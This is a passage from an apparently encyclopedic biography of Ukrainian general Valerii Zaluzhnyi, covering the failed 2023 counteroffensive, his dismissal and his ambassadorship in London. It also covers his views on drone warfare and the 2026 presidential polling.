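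American officers say that in late August their intelligence indicated the Russians were retreating near Robotyne, a village on the way to Tokmak, and Aguto urged Tarnavskyi to advance at once. Tarnavskyi had seen Russian soldiers on a hill, a platoon of 20 to 50 by the American estimate, so he sent drones to check, shelled the hill, and sent drones again. His troops took the village on 28 August, but the delay had given the Russians a day or two to lay mines and bring up reinforcements. The delay probably didn't decide the counteroffensive, although one officer complained that "a damned platoon" had stopped it. Watling and colleagues put the best chance of reaching Tokmak in early August, and think it was already fading by the time Robotyne fell.

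After 100 days the army had retaken about 20 km of ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023). By mid-September commanders no longer expected to reach even Tokmak.

The Americans wanted Sodol's marines to break through at Robotyne. Zaluzhnyi instead made one more attempt elsewhere, sending them to the Kherson region to cross the Dnipro and advance towards Crimea, although the Americans warned him that the operation would fail. The marines gained a foothold at the village of Krynky. For about three days the army could have brought many more troops across, but it did not because it had no way of supplying a large force over the river. That problem was foreseeable, since the General Staff had rejected a Dnipro crossing as the main attack partly because the same supply difficulty had just cost the Russians the west bank. Euromaidan Press says that thousands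 died at Krynky and holds Zaluzhnyi responsible. He did order the crossing, but the fighting there continued for months after he lost his command.

### Would a single thrust have worked?

The best support for Zaluzhnyi's "single fist" is the RUSI paper's judgement that a breakthrough to Tokmak was possible with the force and speed of the original plan. His planning deputy, Lieutenant General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, also blamed "an improper number of forces". But the original plan assumed 12 fully equipped and trained brigades, which Ukraine did not have. The formations that attacked had only two or three mechanised battalions each, with up to five types of armoured vehicle in a single brigade.

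More units in the south would have met the same minefields. Watling and colleagues point out that mines and Russian Lancet attack drones were already keeping Ukrainian guns from moving forward, so extra guns would not have added much fire where it was needed. There was also no room for many more assault companies. They conclude that the real choice was whether to use the reserves or save them, and that using them looks like a mistake.

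Oleh Semenenko, a military scientist at a research institute of the armed forces, went further in March 2026, writing that three or four more brigades in Zaporizhzhia would not have secured even the nearest tactical goals. He cited modelling without giving details, and his institute belonged to an army that Syrskyi then commanded. The Modern War Institute (2025) at West Point published an analysis with no such connection, in which Bryan Bonnema and Moises Jimenez describe the attackers' problem as "a combined arms nightmare" that would have challenged any Western force.

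Critics of the West have a strong case on equipment. Allies took months to agree on what to give and made their main pledges only in January 2023. The vehicles that arrived often differed from those on which the crews had trained, and usually came without manuals or spare parts. Wargames before the offensive had identified minefields and Russian helicopters as serious dangers, yet American demining vehicles arrived as late as August, and Washington approved long-range missiles to strike the helicopters' airfields only in October. On the main axis, Ukraine never had more than 55 guns of the standard Western calibre firing at once. Each had about 70 shells a day at best, and at times as few as ten. Ukrainska Pravda's *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive* (2023) reports that American officials were adamant that Ukraine had received all the weapons it was promised.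 That may well be true, but the allies promised too little and delivered much of it too late.

The argument about air cover is weaker. Euromaidan Press says the West planned an offensive that no NATO army would attempt without control of the air, and then withheld the jets. That describes Ukraine's risk fairly, but according to the RUSI paper, there was not enough time to build a Ukrainian air force that could support ground troops against Russian air defences.

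The General Staff under Zaluzhnyi was also at fault. When its planners saw that they lacked the forces for the original plan, they went ahead with the offensive anyway, instead hoping that a violent first blow would make the Russians panic, as they had at Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues call this the most serious planning error, because the Russians had collapsed at Kharkiv for lack of troops, and by 2023 they had plenty.

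The American general Christopher Donahue had proposed spending a year building new brigades first. Zabrodskyi agreed and told Zaluzhnyi so. "Nobody liked Donahue's recommendations, except me," Zabrodskyi recalled. Waiting also had a disadvantage, since Russia was expanding its army faster than Ukraine was. A concentrated attack in June might have reached Tokmak, but the evidence gives little reason to think it would have reached the sea. Analysts interviewed for Gusiev's *Why did the counteroffensive fail in the summer of 2023?* spread the blame among everyone involved, including Zaluzhnyi.

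### "Stalemate"

On 1 November 2023 The Economist published an interview with Zaluzhnyi and his essay on positional warfare, in which neither side can break through and move fast. This was his first public explanation of why the counteroffensive had stalled, and it did not mention the president's decisions. He compared the front to the First World War and said there would "most likely be no deep and beautiful breakthrough". He said each side could see everything the other did, so any concentration of armour drew fire before it could attack. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect heavy losses to stop Russia, which by his count had at least 150,000 dead.

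In the essay, Zaluzhnyi wrote that to break the deadlock Ukraine needed control of the air, better electronic warfare to jam Russian drones and protect its own, more effective fire against enemy artillery, new means of clearing mines, and more trained reserves. His specific suggestions included drones that catch other drones in nets and jet engines from scrapped aircraft to clear minefields. In the interview he said that breaking the deadlock would take an invention on the scale of gunpowder.

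In September 2025 he wrote in the Ukrainian weekly Dzerkalo Tyzhnia that the offensive had lacked "assets and personnel". He openly blamed Zelensky only in 2026, when many people already expected him to run for president. Euromaidan Press concludes that his explanation changed with the political context. A more charitable reading is that a serving commander can hardly accuse his president in a foreign magazine during a war, and that an army can lack both technology and men. Still, the explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the technology of 2023 ruled out a breakthrough for either side, a few more brigades would probably not have produced one.

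Zelensky publicly rejected the word "stalemate" within days. An official in his office said on television that such comments made the aggressor's work easier. Zelensky also replaced the commander of the special operations forces, Viktor Khorenko, who said he learned from the media that he had been replaced. Later that month the president told The Sun that it was a huge mistake for generals to run a war while thinking of a political career.

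### The mobilisation dispute

By December the quarrel was over who would ask Ukrainians to fight. On 19 December Zelensky said that the military had proposed mobilising another 450,000 to 500,000 people, which made the army responsible for an unpopular proposal. He said he needed more arguments before he could support it, and put the cost at 500 billion hryvnias, about 13 billion dollars.

Zaluzhnyi replied at a press conference a week later that the command had made no formal request for that number, although the General Staff considered it necessary to form new units and replace the losses it expected in 2024. He had already criticised Zelensky's dismissal that August of every regional recruitment chief in an anti-corruption campaign, saying that these men were professionals and now they were gone.

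Both men had a point. Only the government and parliament could change the rules on conscription, and they had delayed doing so. But Zelensky was entitled to ask for a costed plan to support a request for half a million people. After Zaluzhnyi left, Syrskyi reviewed the figure and said it could be much lower.

### The dismissal

At the end of January 2024, Ukrainian and foreign media reported that Zelensky had asked Zaluzhnyi to step down and that he had refused. The president's office denied that he had been dismissed. A few days later CNN published an essay by Zaluzhnyi on the changing design of war. He argued that Ukraine could not match Russia in manpower and should therefore master cheap unmanned systems, which meant "the wholesale redesign of battlefield operations". He thought the country could build the necessary system in five months. In a clear criticism of the government, he also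 wrote that state institutions could not raise the army's numbers "without the use of unpopular measures".

On 8 February Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhnyi and appointed Syrskyi in his place. The president thanked Zaluzhnyi, published a photograph of the two of them smiling and said he had invited him to stay on the team. Zaluzhnyi said that the tasks of 2022 were different from those of 2024 and that everyone had to adapt. The next day Zelensky made him a Hero of Ukraine, the country's highest honour. Shaptala also lost his post as chief of the General Staff.

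Syrskyi took over at one of the worst moments of the war. Kovalenko's *Oleksandr Syrskyi is praised for liberating Kyiv region, reprimanded for Bakhmut* lists the failed offensive, late Western weapons and trouble with mobilisation among the problems he inherited. Nine days into the job, he ordered a retreat from Avdiivka, in the Donetsk region. Zelensky removed him too, in July 2026, after Syrskyi clashed openly with the defence minister (Eckel's *Exit 'The Butcher'*).

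### Why Zelensky did it

Zelensky's stated reason was renewal. He told Italian television on 4 February that Ukraine needed a "reset" that went beyond one person, and he also replaced several other senior officers. Two days before the dismissal, he ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems, in line with the CNN essay. But Syrskyi was an odd choice for a fresh start, because he was eight years older than Zaluzhnyi, had trained in Moscow in the Soviet era, and shared responsibility for the offensive that had just failed.

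The disagreements over strategy are much better documented. Zaluzhnyi and Zelensky had argued over Bakhmut, the state of the war and mobilisation, and Zelensky said after the dismissal that he expected a realistic plan for 2024. But strategy changed little under the new commander. The army stayed on the defensive that spring, and parliament passed a law to tighten mobilisation in April.

Political analysts widely saw the dismissal as an attempt to limit a rival, because Zaluzhnyi was more popular than the president. In December 2023 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 88% of Ukrainians trusted Zaluzhnyi and 62% trusted Zelensky. There is no direct evidence that this was the deciding reason, however, and the dismissal risked making Zelensky less popular. That December, 72% told the institute that they would view Zaluzhnyi's removal negatively. When it polled again in the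 week of the dismissal, trust in Zelensky was 65% among people interviewed before it and 60% among those interviewed after. Trust in Zaluzhnyi was 94% and in Syrskyi 40%.

Zelensky most likely dismissed Zaluzhnyi because he no longer trusted him, for both military and political reasons. Zaluzhnyi had probably stopped trusting Zelensky too, after the SBU's visit to his command post in 2022. By the winter of 2023–24, Zaluzhnyi was publishing his strategic advice abroad, and the president was answering him in press conferences and interviews. Zelensky could have dismissed a less popular general for that alone, and probably sooner.

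## Ambassador in London and possible presidential candidate

On 7 March 2024, a month after dismissing Zaluzhnyi as commander-in-chief, Zelensky named him ambassador to the United Kingdom. The post had been vacant since the previous July, when Zelensky dismissed Vadym Prystaiko, who had criticised him on British television. Zaluzhnyi was still a serving general, and under martial law an officer can leave the army on only a few grounds. In May Zelensky discharged him for health reasons, with the right to wear uniform, and signed the decree, cited by Glavcom, appointing him ambassador. Zaluzhnyi presented his credentials on 10 July.

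In March 2025 he also became Ukraine's permanent representative to the International Maritime Organization, the London-based United Nations shipping agency. Prystaiko had also held both posts, so this was not much of a promotion.

Officially, London was a senior post in the capital of one of Ukraine's most important allies, and Zelensky said that Zaluzhnyi wanted to go into diplomacy. He was a plausible choice because he had a degree in international relations and had worked closely with British officers during the war. Some of those officers were at his command post on the night of the SBU's visit in 2022.

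Sceptics thought Zelensky wanted a popular rival out of the country. An ambassador has to defend the government's policy, and the president can recall him at any time. Both explanations may be true. But the job also had advantages for Zaluzhnyi. Nobody could blame him for what happened at the front after he left. He also kept a public platform, and Ukrainians have not forgotten him.

### At the embassy

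Most of an ambassador's work is private, so it is hard to judge how good Zaluzhnyi is at it. Ukraine's relations with Britain have been close, and in January 2025 Zelensky and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a hundred-year partnership agreement in Kyiv. But it is mainly leaders and ministers who negotiate agreements on that scale, and there is no public evidence that this one depended on Zaluzhnyi.

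His public work as ambassador is mostly advocacy. In early December 2026, for example, after Russian media circulated a fake transcript of a conversation between European leaders, he wrote on Facebook that it was an attempt at "Gleiwitz 2.0", a reference to the attack on a German radio station that the Nazis staged in 1939 as a pretext for invading Poland. According to 24 Kanal's *"There will be no parade in Berlin"* (2026), he called Russia's nuclear threats a bluff meant to frighten Europe into concessions, and urged the West to show that it was not afraid.

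In September 2026 he became the first Ukrainian ambassador to receive the Freedom of the City of London, an honour with medieval origins. According to Glavcom, the embassy said he received it primarily as ambassador, but its statement also mentioned his wartime command. His command was probably the deciding factor, since none of his predecessors had received the honour.

His memoir, *My War*, the first of three planned volumes, came out on 20 December 2024. His wife edited it. His former adviser Dolhanovska also published an admiring book about him that year.

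### The argument about future war

In London, Zaluzhnyi has developed the ideas in the essays he published in The Economist and on CNN's website while he was still in command. He still argues, as he did when explaining the deadlock in 2023, that cheap drones and other sensors monitor the front so closely that anything moving in the open soon draws fire. Armies therefore disperse and dig in, and each side tries to wear the other down in positional warfare. The advantage then passes to whichever side can mass-produce autonomous systems and replace losses.

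In his September 2025 essay in Dzerkalo Tyzhnia, which also discussed the failed counteroffensive, Zaluzhnyi treated innovation as the basis for a long resistance. He had been blunter that May, when he told a weapons-technology forum in Kyiv by video that he hoped nobody in the room still expected "some kind of miracle" to bring peace and the borders of 1991 or 2022. He said Ukraine should fight a high-tech war of survival because it had too few people and too weak an economy for any other kind of war.

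By September 2026, Zaluzhnyi was putting more emphasis on cost. *Future wars will be won not only by those ...* (Mukhina, 2026) reports remarks he made in London about the jet-powered Geran, a faster version of the attack drone that Russia developed from an Iranian design. He said that what had been an expensive missile in the Cold War was now a cheap weapon that an army could fire in large numbers. He believes that cheap, mass-produced technology will win future wars and that having the most advanced systems will not be enough.

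He expects artificial intelligence to play a growing part in this kind of war. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that recognises its own target can finish the attack without the link. Autonomous systems may also let an army keep fewer people near the front, which matters a great deal to a country short of soldiers.

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle made a strong case against this sort of argument in Foreign Affairs in 2023. He argued that new weapons had changed the war less than people thought, because armies adapt to them by dispersing, digging in and hiding. On his account, attacks in Ukraine failed against deep, well-manned defences and succeeded against thin ones, much as in the world wars. The Russian collapse at Kharkiv in 2022 and the failed Ukrainian offensive of 2023 fit this pattern fairly well. But both armies have acquired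 far more drones since Biddle wrote, so Zaluzhnyi's argument is stronger now.

His own example, the Geran, is a Russian weapon, and Russia has the larger economy. If cheap mass production decides wars, Ukraine is in trouble unless its allies produce weapons on a similar scale. This may be one reason he makes the argument so often to audiences in London.

### Washington and NATO

Zaluzhnyi has been unusually outspoken for an ambassador. In March 2025 he spoke at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, a few days after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. He said that American policy was helping to undermine the international order, and warned that Europe could be Russia's next target. He also complained that the West tends to express concern when it should be deterring attacks. The speech came at an awkward time for Zelensky, who was trying to repair relations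 with President Donald Trump after their public quarrel in the Oval Office.

He returned to Chatham House on 23 February 2026 and said NATO was stuck in the doctrine of the Second World War. In 2021 he had called Ukraine's course towards NATO standards irreversible, so he seems to have changed his mind about how much Ukraine can learn from the alliance.

That August, Ukrainian media reported that Zaluzhnyi had said Ukraine would not be in NATO. Ukraine's constitution has committed the state to seeking membership since 2019. On 5 August the foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said the ambassador's words had been taken out of context, according to DSnews. UNN reported that Tykhyi also said the course towards membership had not changed.

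Many people predict that NATO will not admit Ukraine, which is different from opposing its membership. Zaluzhnyi's criticism of the alliance's doctrine does not mean that he wants Ukraine to stop trying to join. He remained ambassador after his comments, whatever he meant by them.

### Will he run?

In December 2025 The New Voice of Ukraine reported that Zaluzhnyi had told Zelensky he would resign as ambassador in early 2026. The two had reportedly discussed making him prime minister or head of the President's Office. Other sources said Zaluzhnyi had considered becoming ambassador in Washington or returning as commander-in-chief. None of this happened, and Budanov, the former head of military intelligence, became head of the President's Office. If the reports were accurate, Zelensky was at least willing to discuss bringing his main rival into the government, where Zaluzhnyi would have shared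 the blame for its decisions.

Zaluzhnyi's interview with the Associated Press in February 2026 made his quarrel with Zelensky public and increased speculation that he would run for president. In early July, Ukrainska Pravda reported that he had told Zelensky he would run. Euronews' *Ukraine's former commander-in-chief to run for president, reports say* (2026) more cautiously described him as reportedly willing to run once the situation allows.

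In public, Zaluzhnyi refuses to discuss running for president while the war continues. Many Ukrainians would think it improper to campaign during the war, but the refusal is also convenient for him, because a declared candidate could hardly go on representing the president he hoped to replace.

Later that month Zelensky dismissed the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in a government reshuffle. Fedorov, a 35-year-old reformer with a background in technology, had been in office for only half a year. Days of street protests followed his dismissal. On 21 July Zelensky also replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief with Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi, who was 43 and had led the land forces from 2024 to 2025. Reuters' *Ukraine gets new top commander* (2026) calls this the biggest shake-up of the military leadership since the war began. According to Euronews' *Zelenskyy replaces Oleksandr Syrskyi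 with Mykhailo Drapatyi* (2026), Zelensky acted under pressure from civil society and the protesters.

Zaluzhnyi stayed in London throughout the crisis and was not reappointed commander-in-chief. For a while, the crisis made Fedorov a new competitor to him. In an August poll by the Ukrainian firm SOCIS, Fedorov came third among possible presidential candidates, with 13.1% of decided voters.

### The polls of 2026

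Zaluzhnyi looks much stronger in polls on trust than in polls on voting intention, because a respondent can trust several people but vote for only one. The two kinds of poll therefore need to be compared separately.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Zaluzhnyi | Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIIS, 9–14 January | Trust | 72% | 62% |
| Rating Group, 25–26 November | Trust | 65% | 59% |
| Active Group, 10 January | First round, all respondents | 14.9% | 21.7% |
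| SOCIS, 12–18 March | First round, all respondents | 19.3% | 22.6% |
| Sociopolis, 16–21 September | First round, all respondents | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Rating Group, 25–26 November | First round, all respondents | 18.6% | 31.0% |
| Sociopolis, 16–21 September | Runoff, all respondents | 46.1% | 28.0% |

The January trust figures come from a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) poll, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy less trusted than Zaluzhny and Budanov* (2026). Only 601 people took part, and 112.ua's *Poll Shows Over 70% of Ukrainians Trust Military Leaders Budanov and Zaluzhnyi* gives a margin of error of up to 5.3 points. Even so, trust in Zaluzhnyi had clearly fallen from the 88% that KIIS found in December 2023. In a November Rating Group poll, 28% distrusted him and 39% distrusted Zelensky (24 Kanal's *Zelensky, Zaluzhnyi or Budanov* (2026)).

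The January poll, an online survey of 800 people published as *Active Group, 12 January 2026*, is the least useful on voting intention. It gave Zelensky a ten-point lead among decided voters, but less than three weeks earlier the same company had found a gap of under two points, according to *Opinion polls results*, a Ukrainian collection of surveys. Opinion seldom changes that fast, so much of the difference may be noise. The SOCIS poll in Protz (2026), *Zelenskyy and ambassador Zaluzhnyi lead presidential ratings*, had the two men about three points apart in March, and by September they were level.

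Zaluzhnyi has polled strongly for a runoff, which Ukraine holds between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority in the first round. An August SOCIS poll had him beating Zelensky by 66.2% to 33.8%, Polskie Radio reported, counting only people who had decided and were ready to vote (korabelov.info's *Who can beat Zelensky*). A September Sociopolis poll had a similar result among decided voters, 62.2% to 37.8%, but about a quarter of all respondents chose neither man (ForUA's *Zaluzhnyi ahead of Zelensky in a possible second round* (2026)).

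Some of this support came from opposition to Zelensky, who would also have lost to Budanov and Fedorov in the same September poll. But Zaluzhnyi would have comfortably beaten both of them, so his support was not only a protest against Zelensky.

Zelensky's support in Rating Group polls then rose from 22.9% in October, as 24 Kanal reported, to 31% in late November. Trust in Zaluzhnyi rose only from 64% to 65% between the two polls. So Zelensky opened his lead mostly by winning over other voters, and there is little sign that Zaluzhnyi's support collapsed.

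American pressure is one likely cause of Zelensky's recovery. Trump said that Ukraine needed a new president who could agree to end the war, which may well have led some Ukrainians to rally behind Zelensky. h.ua's *Zelensky leads the hypothetical presidential ranking* (2026) links to a KIIS poll from October in which trust in him rose from 43% to 57% after a deal between Washington and Moscow that Ukrainian media call the "diesel deal". The runoff polls predate this recovery, so Zaluzhnyi's lead may have shrunk since.

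There are reasons to be cautious about all these numbers. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, notes that wartime pollsters rely heavily on telephone interviews, which many people refuse, and that migration within the country makes it harder to find a representative sample. Some respondents also worry about sounding unpatriotic. Trust in Zelensky was 61% when KIIS asked people for their own opinion but 53% when it asked what an acquaintance thought of him, which suggests that ordinary polls may overstate trust in a wartime president. The Sociopolis survey also left out Ukrainians living abroad, who could be a large group of voters in an election.

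There is no date for such an election. Zelensky's five-year term ran out in 2024, but Ukraine holds no national elections under martial law. *Ukraine: if elections are held this spring, who might be the next president?* (Mathers, 2026) describes how Trump made an election a condition for American security guarantees. No election took place that spring. In October Zelensky said that Ukraine could hold elections if there were a complete 60-day ceasefire, and that he was ready to run again.

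Zaluzhnyi was still ambassador on 6 December 2026, Armed Forces Day, when he marked the army's 35th anniversary with a column for the news channel 24 Kanal that attacked its personnel policy since his dismissal. According to Glavcom's summary, he wrote that the army had promoted recent academy graduates to posts that require years of experience and replaced them with former civilians. He said that reserve battalions were overcrowded with "yesterday's heroes", and that soldiers who had learned to beat a stronger enemy often had no chance even to pass on what they knew. He also wrote that the army was still defending the country by a code that neither the enemy nor politicisation could break.
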